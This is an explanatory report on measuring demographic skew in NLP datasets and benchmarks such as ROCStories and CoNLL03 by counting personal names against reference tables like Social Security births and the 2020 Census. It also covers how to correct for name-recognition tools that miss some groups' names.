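# Measuring Demographic Skew in NLP Datasets Through the Names They Contain

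## What names can show about a dataset

Measuring demographic skew through names means counting the personal names in a dataset and comparing them with the names of a real population. The datasets come from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language. Researchers use them to train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the names belong to invented people. Someone paid to write a five-sentence story, for example, may be free to choose any name for the main character. Across tens of thousands of stories, the characters may or may not resemble the real population.

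*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced ROCStories, a collection of everyday stories from which software could learn which events normally follow others. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 932 paid workers wrote the 49,255 stories that the researchers approved, at an average of 26 cents each. The workers could write about anything, but the sample stories they saw contained names. In one sample, marked unacceptable because it was unrealistic, a puppy challenged a kitten to a basketball game; in the acceptable version, Bill challenged Sam. Another sample followed a schoolgirl named Miley. These samples may well have influenced the names some workers chose. The number of stories per worker also varied widely. The average was about 53, but one worker wrote 3,057, so a single person's taste in names could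 shape about 6% of the collection.

### Kinds of dataset

ROCStories is a crowdsourced dataset, meaning that many workers, paid per task and usually recruited through an online platform, wrote its text. In other crowdsourced datasets, the workers only label existing text. ROCStories is also a training set, the material from which a model learns. The same project produced a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. This benchmark, the Story Cloze Test, has 3,742 items in which a system reads four sentences and picks the sensible ending. By the time of *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018), the training set contained 98,161 stories.

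A pretraining corpus is much larger. It is the body of text from which a language model first learns, before anyone trains it on something as specific as short stories. For OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, it ran to about 3.9 billion documents, according to Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*

Many benchmarks rely on crowd labour. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined 30 widely used benchmarks and found that the makers of half of them had hired workers through Mechanical Turk. But text collected from crowdworkers may no longer be written by people. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model-written answers. In surveys run in mid-2025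 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) flagged under 10% of participants on the platform Prolific as suspected users of language models, against over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. The names in ROCStories reflect the habits of its workers, but those in a story collection gathered on Mechanical Turk last year might have been generated by a language model, so the date of a dataset now matters to anyone counting its names.

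### Why count names

Stories, news reports and school maths problems are full of names, and names are easier to count than most other signs of who a text is about. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that a personal name identifies an individual and also places them in categories that matter to their society, such as sex, religion or descent.

Public records in the United States can be used to measure how first names relate to sex, age, race and ethnicity. The Social Security Administration's *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications* gives the sex and year of birth of people with each name, from 1880 on. *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018) uses mortgage applications to give the breakdown of people with each of 4,250 first names across six racial and ethnic groups. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*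 (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) provides similar data for 136,000 first names, drawn from the voter files of six Southern states. A reference table is an outside list of this kind that includes the number of people with each name.

People tend to forget that names are also associated with birth year. Silver and McCann (2014), in *How to Tell Someone's Age When All You Know Is Their Name*, combined Social Security birth data with life tables to estimate the ages of living Americans. In 2014 the median Mildred was 78, and half of all Brittanys were between 19 and 25. The name Joseph is almost no help in estimating age, because the middle half of living Josephs ranged from 21 to 56.

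Counting the names in a dataset measures how often name-associated groups appear in it. A name-associated group is the gender or ethnic group to which most people with a given name belong in a reference table. Any individual with that name may belong to a different group.

Social scientists were using these associations long before language models existed. The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a job-application experiment that built on British tests going back to 1970. The researchers sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, half with a white-sounding name such as Emily Walsh and half with a Black-sounding name such as Jamal Jones. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned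 the names at random, the rest of the résumé cannot explain the gap.

The names used in "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" came from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. The researchers looked for names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would guess from each name. A few names failed this second test. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many of the people asked did not perceive them that way. A name's statistical association with a race can therefore differ from the impression it makes on a reader, and researchers need to know which of the two their study depends on. The experiment, which changed the name and held everything else fixed, was an earlier version of the name-swap tests that NLP researchers now run on models.

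### What to count

Counting distinct names can show the opposite skew from counting mentions, because a distinct name counts once however often it occurs, while every occurrence is a mention. Suppose a dataset has thirteen stories, and each names only its hero, once. Ten of the heroes are called Tom, and the other three are called Anna, Beth and Carla. Women's names make up three of the four distinct names but only three of the thirteen mentions.

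Real naming habits produce the same effect. Gautam and colleagues report that in Israel's population registry, names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of the people over a century but made up only 2.93% of the distinct names. American parents choose from a wider range of names for girls than for boys. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that the average name in the Social Security data therefore leans well towards female, although the population is close to evenly split. An even split between women's and men's names is thus the wrong baseline when counting the distinct names in a dataset.

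Characters are a possible middle unit between mentions of a name and distinct names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) count each character once, however often the story repeats the name, and count two characters who share a name as two. For fiction, this is often closer to what people mean by representation, since a longer story about one Tom may repeat his name more often without adding another Tom.

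### Three meanings of skew

In the narrow sense skew is a difference between the shares of names, or of name-associated groups, in a dataset and in the reference population. In practice people use the word for three things:

- Unequal group shares. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) searched the training text of CoNLL03, a collection of news stories, for names on its own lists. It found 148 occurrences of white men's names, 17 of white women's and none of Black women's.
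- A few names repeated very often. The same search turned up 68 occurrences of Muslim men's names, and 49 of them were Ahmed.
- Names tied to stereotyped roles. In two of the benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues examined, several of the ten commonest occupations for men were in sport, while those for women leaned towards entertainment.

Group shares and repetition measure how often names appear, while stereotyped roles concern how a text uses those names. These should be measured separately because a dataset can do well on one and badly on another. For example, CoNLL03 has four times as many mentions of Muslim men as of white women, but only 19 of the mentions of Muslim men use a name other than Ahmed.

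A dataset can name men and women equally often and still associate them with different traits. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) took stories from ROCStories, replaced every character's name with a neutral placeholder, and had a program infer what each sentence implied about the protagonist. Male protagonists still scored higher on words related to intellect, and female protagonists on words related to appearance. The program may have added some bias of its own, but adding more women to such stories would not change how the stories portray them. Name counts measure how often each gender appears, and they show little about association unless the words around the names are also examined.

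A skew is not automatically a fault. *NameBERT* (2026) compared the first names of US-based academic authors with Social Security births from 1954 to 1999. It used what this report calls a representation ratio, which is a name's share in the dataset divided by its share in the reference population, so 1 means the shares are equal. The ratio was 1.01 for Paul, 0.23 for Ashley and 0.12 for Brittany. Most Brittanys were too young to have published much, so their low ratio does not necessarily mean that academia excluded them.

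Whether a gap is wrong depends on what the dataset is for. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which covers the characters that models invent, distinguishes a reference, the record of what a population looks like, from a target, a view of what the output should look like. Moving from a reference to a target requires an argument about whose representation matters and why. Kraft and colleagues include that argument in their definition by calling a benchmark socially biased when its statistical skew corresponds to "societal gradients of power and injustice", which the shortage of people named Brittany presumably does not.

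### Skew in training data and in benchmarks

Skew in training data can shape what a model learns, because the model has only the patterns in its text to learn from. *Hi, my name is Martha* (Smith and Williams, 2021) gives the example of a training corpus in which the name Sarah happens to occur only in sentences about sandwiches. A model may treat that link as part of what "Sarah" means, whereas a person would see it as a coincidence.

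Frequencies can also carry over from a dataset to a model trained on it. Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on ROCStories, had it write 9,796 new stories, and judged each protagonist's gender from pronouns. In the human-written stories with the same titles, they found 3,127 female and 4,231 male protagonists, so 42.5% of those they could classify were female. In the model's stories, they found 2,078 female and 3,619 male protagonists, or 36.5% female. The imbalance reappeared and seems to have grown. The growth is less certain because pronouns identified the protagonist's gender in only 58% of the model's stories, a clearly lower rate than for the human ones, and the unclassified protagonists could have moved the female share in either direction.

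However, a model doesn't simply reproduce the name frequencies in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno asked four current models for 20,000 stories and found an Elias in 26.5% of them. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with about 4 times per million in the fiction within OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and 53 times per million in the stories used for that model's later training. Some part of the training process evidently amplified a rare name. A skewed training set is therefore a reason to check a model's output, but it doesn't reliably predict that output.

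Ideally, no model learns from a benchmark, but the benchmark's skew determines whose cases the score covers. If a benchmark had 900 questions about people with English names and 100 about people with Vietnamese names, a model that got 90% of the first group and 60% of the second right would score 87%. Without the Vietnamese-name questions it would score 90%, though it would be no better at them. Developers would also have little reason to fix the weakness, because a ten-point improvement on the Vietnamese names would raise the total by only one point. Kraft and colleagues argue that a biased benchmark pulls development towards its own bias, since good results on popular benchmarks bring researchers visibility and credibility. This effect on model behaviour is indirect and harder to demonstrate than the effect of training text, but it reaches every model that competes on the benchmark, whatever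 its training data.

### The steps of a measurement

A full measurement has six steps, and errors in the early ones pass silently into the later ones.

1. Choose the population. Living Americans, babies born in one year and the workers who wrote the text are all defensible comparisons for a US dataset, and they give different answers.
2. Find the names and count them. The usual tool is named entity recognition (NER), software that marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. Somebody also has to decide whether the unit is the distinct name, the character or the mention.
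3. Estimate the groups from a reference table. One option is fractional assignment, which splits a mention in proportion to the name's bearers: if 70% of them are women, the mention adds 0.7 to the women's total and 0.3 to the men's.
4. Calculate the gap between dataset and population, and check that it is larger than chance would produce.
5. Test whether the gap matters to a model. *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (2023), for one, found that the frequency of a name directly affected predictions on a commonsense test.
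6. Correct the dataset if there is reason to, and measure again. Correction can be quite blunt. For *Inferring the Reader* (2021), a study of automatic story writing, the researchers stripped the names out of ROCStories and put numbered tags in their place, so that no particular name could sway the model.

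## Choosing the population to compare with

The choice of reference table can determine whether a name looks common or rare in a dataset. A table supplies each name's share of some population, which is the denominator of the representation ratio, and the breakdown by sex or ethnicity of the people with that name. Some tables give a fairly reliable breakdown but very inaccurate shares.

### Social Security births

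The Social Security births file is a common source of gender data. According to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*, it covers people born in the 50 states or Washington, D.C. who applied for a Social Security card. It leaves out immigrants, and births in Puerto Rico and the other territories are in a separate file. Coverage of older people is incomplete because Social Security began only in the 1930s and many people born before 1937 never applied. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* starts at 1938 for this reason. The file includes births up to 2025.

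The agency doesn't correct the entries, so some people are listed under the wrong sex, and "Baby" and "Unknown" appear as names. It removes hyphens and spaces, so Julie-Anne and Julieanne count as one name, but it counts Caitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelynn separately. Anyone counting names in a dataset has to follow the same conventions, or some names will fail to match. The file has no information on race or ethnicity.

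To protect privacy, the agency withholds names with fewer than five occurrences, so the counts in the file add up to less than the number of births. Time's *The Social Security Administration’s Baby Names Data* recommends correcting for this with the agency's published totals of new cards issued each year to each sex. The website's lists of the top 1,000 names omit far more births than the full download does. Figures in the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names* imply that these lists miss 24% of the boys born in 2025 and 33% of the girls, so a reference based on them overstates the share of men.

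Several NLP papers call the Social Security baby-name file census data. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) describes its source as "139 years of U.S. census baby names". The US census takes place every ten years and can't produce annual baby names, and *What's in a Name?* (2021) attributes a file with the same 139-year span to Social Security. *NameBERT* also calls its Social Security names "Census names". *In-Contextual Gender Bias Suppression for Large Language Models* (2023) credits the Census Bureau with lists of popular names for children born in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, which are probably Social Security lists too. The label matters because a reader will take "census" to mean everyone living in the country.

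### The 2020 Census names

Census data on first names was scarce until this year. The U.S. Census Bureau released files of women's and men's first names after the 1990 Census, and *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) still used them. Those files have fewer than 5,700 first names and, according to the Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census*, came from a follow-up survey rather than the census itself. After the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau published only surnames.

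In April 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau published first names again, broken down by sex and by race and Hispanic origin (*Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, 2026). The full tables list the 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames that occurred at least 100 times. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) calculated in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that the first names cover 91.1% of the 331.4 million people in the census, and the surnames 90.2%. These tables are now the best starting point for a dataset meant to describe people living in the United States around 2020, because they include immigrants and exclude people who had died before the census.

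The 100-person cut-off affects some groups more than others. Dasanaike and Imai looked up about two million voters from Florida and North Carolina in the census files. Their counts imply that the first name was missing for about 14% of Black voters and a fifth of Asian voters, compared with under 2% of white voters. A researcher who drops unmatched names will therefore undercount Black and Asian characters, especially those with distinctive names.

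Two other limits matter less. The tables don't include year of birth, so they can't supply the names of, say, Americans in their thirties. The Bureau also alters counts slightly to protect privacy, which makes some of them negative. It removes the negative counts from the ordinary files but keeps them in a research version, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*. The research version is probably safer for adding up small groups across thousands of names, because removing the negative counts would push the totals up.

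Most married American women take their husband's surname, so for some of them the surname table reflects the husband's ethnicity. This affects news and biography more than stories that give only first names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a standard method that predicts race from surname, first name and address. It was right for 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

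### Mortgage applicants and Southern voters

Before the census release, researchers who wanted ethnicity for first names mostly chose between Tzioumis's mortgage table and the voter tables of Rosenman and colleagues. Much published work relies on these tables. For example, *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) uses the voter tables for race and Social Security data for gender, so each name's race and gender labels come from different populations.

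The mortgage table draws on about 2.66 million first names from applications made between 2007 and 2010. Its six groups are white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. It has only 4,250 names, but they are common enough that Rosenman and colleagues found them in 85.6% of the records in their own voter files. Its weakness is that mortgage applicants don't represent the whole population. The applicants were 82.3% white and 4.2% Black, and Rosenman and colleagues estimate that about 44% were women. Children, most young adults, and many renters are missing.

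The voter tables use data from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and the Carolinas between 2018 and 2021, with five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other. Registered voters must be adult citizens. In these states, 21.8% of registered voters were Black, 7.9% Hispanic and 1.6% Asian, compared with 12.1%, 18.7% and 5.9% of the national population in the 2020 Census.

The total of 136,000 first names is a little misleading. Rosenman and colleagues combined seven copies of each state's register, taken at different dates, so a person who stayed registered throughout is counted seven times. They kept names that appear at least 25 times, and four such people are enough to meet that threshold. About 43% of the first names appear 25 to 49 times, and for many of these the ethnic breakdown may be based on fewer than ten people.

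An uneven mix of people distorts the racial breakdown of a name even if naming habits are the same everywhere. Suppose 1 in 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in 5,000 white Americans have a certain name, and nobody else does. The people with that name would be 63% Black among the Southern voters, 51% Black in the country as a whole, and 20% Black among the mortgage applicants. A researcher who assigns each name to its majority group would call it a Black name using the first two tables and a white name using the third.

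The remedy is to take from the table the share of each group that has the name, and multiply it by that group's share of the population of interest:

people with the name in group *g* = (share of *g* with the name) × (number of people in *g*)

Dividing by the sum over all groups gives the corrected breakdown. Rosenman and colleagues publish the shares needed for this calculation. The correction assumes, for example, that Asian Americans in the South have the same mix of names as Asian Americans elsewhere, which isn't quite true. The surnames Nguyen and Patel are more common among Asian voters in these files than among Asian Americans nationally.

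Rosenman and colleagues checked the surnames in the voter tables against the 2010 Census. The two sets of breakdowns correlated at 0.95 or higher for every group except "other", where the correlation was 0.16. Several of the worst mismatches were surnames of the Lumbee, a Native American people in North Carolina, which the census mostly puts under "other" and the voter files under white or Black. Nobody could run the same check on first names in 2023 because there was no recent census table, but there is one now.

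*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) offers a wider alternative based on voter data, with records from 96.7% of the country's postal-code areas. Despite this coverage, not every state asks voters their race, so for many people the race comes from a separate ethnicity field.

### From births to living people

*What's in a Name?* counted 351.7 million babies in the Social Security file for 1880 to 2018, some 20 million more than the US population in 2020. Since the file also leaves out immigrants, tens of millions of the people in it must be dead. Using only recent births doesn't bring the names much closer to those of the living population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) shows little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and those of everyone living in the country that year.

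To turn births into an estimate of the living population:

1. Take the number of babies given the name in each year, separately for girls and boys.
2. Multiply each number by the share of people born that year who are still alive at the date of interest. Life tables give this share by sex.
3. Add up the survivors from all years.
4. Add the immigrants who have the name.
5. Divide by the total living population to get the name's share.

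Steps 1 to 4 amount to

*N* = Σ (births in year *y* × share of year *y* still alive) + immigrants

Here is an invented example with three years of birth and two women's names, Edna and Zoey. Each has 100,000 births in total.

| Year of birth | Share alive in 2020 | Ednas born | Ednas alive | Zoeys born | Zoeys alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 10% | 80,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950 | 80% | 15,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
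| 2000 | 98% | 5,000 | 4,900 | 90,000 | 88,200 |
| Immigrants | | | 100 | | 3,800 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A story collection with 20 Ednas and 80 Zoeys would match the living population, which has four Zoeys for every Edna. Compared with births, where the two names are equally common, the same collection would seem to underrepresent Ednas.

Immigrants are hard to count by name because no public file gives their first names by year of arrival. Leaving them out barely changes the estimate for Edna, but it makes names such as Maria or Mohammed look rarer in the population than they are, so a dataset appears to over-represent them. The 2020 Census allows a rough correction. Subtracting the estimated survivors from the census count for a name leaves a remainder that should be mostly immigrants. Some of the remainder will be people who gave the census a nickname or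 a spelling that isn't on their Social Security record.

The calculation also applies one survival rate to everyone of the same sex and age. Black Americans have had shorter lives on average, so the calculation will somewhat overestimate the number of living people with distinctively Black names.

Now that census first names are available, the adjustment is no longer necessary for the population of 2020. It is still the way to estimate the names of Americans in 1995, or of those aged 25 to 40. Restricting the range of birth years is a cruder way to do the same thing. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) picked its names for women and men from births between 1960 and 2023, which excludes most of the dead but also every living person over 64.

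### How much of a gap is age

*NameBERT* compares US-based academic authors with Social Security births, using a ratio that can reflect several causes at once. The median representation ratio across the 100 most common names was 0.54, so a typical popular name was about half as common among the authors as among the births.

*NameBERT* attributes the shortfall to the 12.4% of author entries with an abbreviated first name, such as "Q.", and the 10.3% with a first name that isn't in the Social Security records, such as Yin or Tsai. These account for only about half of the shortfall. If the two groups don't overlap, the listed names share the remaining 77.3% of entries, and a name with an ordinary share of those would score 0.77. The further drop to 0.54 must have other causes. One is age, and another is probably that many US academics grew up abroad and have names that appear in the births file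 but aren't popular there.

Age is easiest to see in individual names. Stephen (1.04) and George (1.08) scored about as high as Paul (1.01), and Brandon (0.20) scored about as low as Ashley (0.23). Dividing by 0.773 to set aside the abbreviated and unlisted names raises Paul's score to 1.31 and Ashley's to 0.30. Paul is still more than four times as well represented as Ashley. Abbreviation could explain that gap only if Ashleys abbreviate their names far more often than Pauls do.

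Formal spelling probably contributes little to the median. Academics almost never publish as Dick or Bob, but most men who go by those nicknames were also registered at birth as Richard or Robert, so both counts in the ratio use the formal name. Even so, Richard scored 0.69 and Robert 0.67. Crowdsourced stories have the opposite problem, because their writers favor the name Tom, while the births file has far more boys called Thomas.

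*NameBERT* concludes that abbreviation, missing names and age cause the gaps more than social stratification does. That is plausible, but the published ratios are not enough to show it. The three names with reported ratios of 1 or more are all men's, and the paper gives no figure for a woman's name of the same generation, such as Susan or Linda. Brandon's low ratio suggests that age matters a great deal, but a shortage of women among older academics could also contribute. Weighting births by the ages of working academics, then comparing women's and men's names within each generation, would separate the effect of age from that of gender.

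### English-language datasets outside the United States

A dataset in English may have little to do with Americans. Its writers may live in India or Nigeria, or a company may want it to test a chatbot in Britain. A US name table will lack many of the names and may give the wrong demographic breakdown for some it includes. Jean is usually a woman's name in American records and a man's in French ones. The racial or ethnic group a surname suggests can also depend on the population, even within one country. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list typical Asian surnames. The list included Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black.

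Other countries also have official name tables, but they differ in what they record. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) used French records of first names by gender and year from 1908 to 2022, which go back far enough for the age adjustment. Its Canadian records cover only 2013 to 2020, so they describe young children. Neither set of records helps with measuring ethnicity.

Lebanon's 2018 voter register, which Chasalow and colleagues collected from government records, links names to religious sect. A researcher could use it to build a table of names by sect, though only for adult voters. The categories have to fit the country, so American racial categories would not be useful in Lebanon, nor would a breakdown by sect in the United States.

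Chasalow and colleagues point out that tables of names by ethnic group rarely exist outside the United States. Their method instead uses lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and corrects them using data on where people with similar names live. The method gave well-calibrated probabilities for the Lebanese voters, but it needs a register of real people with their locations, so for many countries only a gender comparison may be possible.

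If the people in a dataset come from several countries, the reference population should be a mixture of those countries. For a dataset that is meant to be 70% American and 30% French, a name's expected share is 0.7 times its share among Americans plus 0.3 times its share among French people.

### A rule for choosing

Before counting anything, researchers should write down the population that the dataset is said to describe, including a place, a date and an age range. Whether the dataset ought to match that population is a separate question. Researchers should then compare the dataset with the reference table closest to that population, and repeat the comparison with a second table.

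| The dataset claims to describe | Start with | Repeat with |
|---|---|---|
| People in the US around 2020, by gender | 2020 Census first names | Social Security births, adjusted for survival |
| US adults at another date, by gender | Social Security births, adjusted for survival | 2020 Census first names |
| US adults around 2020, by ethnicity | 2020 Census first names | Voter tables, reweighted to national group shares |
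| US schoolchildren, by gender | Social Security births for the right years | The same file, a few years either side |

Anyone who uses ready-made software has already chosen a population, perhaps without noticing. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) lists the data behind the common tools. For race, wru and predictrace use the census, while ethnicolr, rethnicity and pyethnicity use voter files. For gender, the R package called gender uses Social Security records, and Genderize.io pools names from many countries, so it can't represent any one of them.

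The second table should leave out different people than the first does. Social Security births and the Southern voter tables both omit immigrants who aren't citizens, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a dataset has enough Hispanic or Asian names. If the two comparisons disagree, as comparisons with births and with living people do for the name Edna, researchers should publish both ratios and name the table used for each.

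## Finding and counting names in text

After choosing a reference table, researchers count the names in the dataset. Reading tens of thousands of stories by hand would take too long, so they use software to find the names. The software misses some groups' names more often than others', so part of a measured skew can come from its errors. If it missed the same fraction of every group's names, each group's share would still be correct.

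### Three ways to find a name

The simplest way to find names in text is to match every capitalised word against a list of names, such as the Social Security births file. In the question "Will May drive to Charlotte with Jordan?", this method finds four names, but only May and Jordan are people. Will is a verb, and Charlotte is a city in North Carolina.

A longer list can make this worse. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) took first names from Tzioumis's mortgage table to test privacy software. The names that belong mostly to Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders included In, My, Do and So. A program that searched for every name in that table would count an Asian name in every sentence beginning with "In" or "So", and would greatly overstate how many Asian people the dataset mentions.

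NER software, or a tagger for short, also uses the surrounding words. It learns from text in which people have marked the names by hand, and it can usually tell that "Will" and "May" are not people's names in "Will it rain in May?" It typically errs by overlooking a real person whose name looks like something else.

The third way, entity linking, connects each mention to an entry in a database of known people, such as Wikidata. Kraft and colleagues used it on question-answering benchmarks. The database records a celebrity's gender and occupation, so researchers don't need to estimate them from the name. Invented characters have no entry, so a linker should leave them unmatched, but it might mistake Miley, the schoolgirl in the ROCStories sample, for the singer Miley Cyrus.

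| Text | List matching | NER | Entity linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charlotte is at school" (a girl) | Finds her | May tag her as a place | May link her to the city |
| "Will it rain in May?" (nobody) | Finds two people | Usually finds nobody | Usually finds nobody |
| "Tommy ran home" (an invented boy) | Finds him if the list has nicknames | Usually finds him | Has no entry for him |
| "Jordan scored 40 points" (Michael Jordan) | Counts Jordan as a first name | Finds a person, but not his first name | Can identify him as a man |

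Before counting, researchers also need to decide whether to treat nicknames as separate names, which would make Will, Bill and William three names instead of one. As with variant spellings, the dataset and the reference table have to follow the same rule.

A common compromise is to use a tagger to find people, then look up their first names in a table. This removes most false matches, such as the verb "will", but the count still omits anyone the tagger misses.

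### Whose names the taggers miss

Mehrabi and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2019. They put the names from 139 years of US births into nine templates, such as "Charlotte is a person" and "Charlotte is at school", and ran the results through five taggers: Flair, CoreNLP and three sizes of spaCy. For each sex and year of birth they calculated two error rates:

- unweighted error = distinct names not tagged as a person ÷ all distinct names
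- weighted error = babies given those names ÷ all babies

With "is a person" as the template, the weighted error was higher for women's names in every comparison, and the unweighted error was higher in all but four close cases.

The weighted rate shows that the taggers failed on popular names as well as rare ones. Flair tagged Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora as places, and 39,471 girls born in 2018 had one of these names. The five most common boys' names that Flair got wrong, which included Jordan and Christian, belonged to 20,930 boys born that year. Updates didn't always help. One version of CoreNLP failed to tag June at all, and the next tagged it as a date.

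These results are now mainly of historical interest. The taggers have changed, and few real texts contain sentences like "Charlotte is a person". Later audits disagree about gender:

- Cimitan, Alves Pinto and Geierhos (2024), in *Curation of Benchmark Templates for Measuring Gender Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, trained an English and a German tagger and tried 1,370 first names in each of 300 sentences. The taggers missed girls' names more often in 271 sentences and boys' names more often in 20.
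- In a test by Mansfield and colleagues using first names from New York births, Google's tool missed 39.8% of women's names and 33.1% of men's. Amazon's tool did slightly better on women's names, missing 23.7% of them and 25.6% of men's.
- Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, put full names into hospital notes and ran nine tools on them. All nine found women's names at least as well as men's.
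- Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, found that most of their models did about equally well on men's and women's names.

So it would be a mistake to assume that a tagger undercounts women. Some do, and others undercount men.

Differences by ethnic origin are larger and more consistent, but they also depend on the tool. Mansfield and colleagues compared Asian and white first names that were about equally common. Google's tool missed 51.2% of the Asian names and 18.6% of the white ones. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, a count based on that tool would put the Asian share at 37.5% instead of 50%. Xiao and colleagues found that their tools, on average, recognised very rare white names better than moderately common Asian ones.

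The same problem appears in Danish. *Detecting intersectionality in NER models* (Lassen, Almasi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the people's names in a hand-marked corpus with names from various lists, then ran 11 taggers on the result. Only Polyglot, an older tagger, did significantly better on common Danish names for men than on those for women. All but one tagger did significantly worse on names of Muslim origin, and all 11 did worse on unisex names.

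Replacing common Danish names with Muslim-origin ones lowered some taggers' scores much more than others'. The best tagger went from 89.1 to 88.3, while spaCy's medium-sized model went from 78.2 to 64.6. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed names and false ones. They also cover places and organisations, so they are not reliable estimates of how many people's names a tagger misses.

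Names that are also ordinary words are hard for tools to find in any group. Across the three tools that Mansfield and colleagues tested, the miss rate was 42% for first names with another English meaning and 24% for the rest. In the hospital notes, An was the hardest first name to find. But double meanings don't explain the whole ethnic gap. The tools missed Blessing, a mostly Black name, far more often than Joy, a mostly Asian name in the same data.

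Cimitan and colleagues also found a larger gender gap in sentences that gave less of a hint that the name belonged to a person. To identify these sentences, they blanked out each name and had a language model fill the gap. If its top prediction was a word like "he" or "someone", they took the sentence to imply a person. The finding is mildly good news for anyone counting names in crowdsourced stories, where characters usually do things like cry, run or go to school. Names in a bare list would probably be harder to detect.

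General-purpose language models can also do the tagging. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models, and 11 recognised at least 96% of popular American first names. The 12 models recognised between 59% and 87% of real but unusual names that differ by one letter from a place, company, disease, mineral or bacterium, such as Versache. Two Gemini 3.0 models added later recognised 92% to 93% of these unusual names, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. The test texts were two sentences long and written to be ambiguous, so the results don't give an error rate for ordinary stories.

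### Correcting for missed names

The remedy is to measure how many names the tagger misses in each group and adjust the counts. The share of real names that a tagger finds is its recall. To estimate recall, someone marks every name in a random sample of the dataset, without seeing the tagger's output, and then checks how many of those names the tagger found. The adjustment is then

corrected count = mentions found ÷ recall

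Suppose a tagger finds 320 mentions of women's names and 540 of men's, and its recall on the hand-labelled sample is 0.80 for women's names and 0.90 for men's.

| | Found | Recall | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names | 320 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Men's names | 540 | 0.90 | 600 |
| Women's share | 37.2% | | 40.0% |

Almost three percentage points of the apparent shortage of women came from the tagger. If recall had been 0.80 for both groups, correcting for it would have raised both counts but left the women's share at 37.2%.

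Counts also need correcting for false matches. Multiplying the number of mentions found by the tagger's precision, the share of its finds that really are names, removes the expected number of false matches. The result is then divided by recall. This correction matters most for list matching and other rule-based methods. Philter, a rule-based tool that Xiao and colleagues tested, had a precision of 0.227, so more than three quarters of what it marked as names were not names. Its recall barely differed between groups, but its counts could still be skewed because the false matches might mostly fall into one group.

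The hand-labelled sample has to be reasonably large. If the recall figures in the example came from 200 women's and 200 men's mentions, the corrected share of 40% would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The real uncertainty would be greater, because a tagger that misses Charlotte's name once will probably miss it throughout the story.

The sample should also come from the dataset itself, because recall on one kind of text doesn't reliably predict recall on another. spaCy found only 62.9% of the names in the hospital notes. Even a current tool can leave names behind in real documents. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a recent tool for removing personal details, missed at least one name in 66.6% of a sample of criminal cases. A tool can have a rate this high and still find most names. If each case had 20 mentions and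 the tool found 95% of them independently, it would still miss at least one in 64% of cases.

For small groups, a random sample may contain too few names to estimate recall. A researcher can instead use the Danish method of taking sentences from the dataset, replacing the people's names with names from the group, and counting how many the tagger finds. This gives as many test cases as needed. However, as Lassen and colleagues acknowledge, minority names may normally occur in different kinds of sentences from those in the test.

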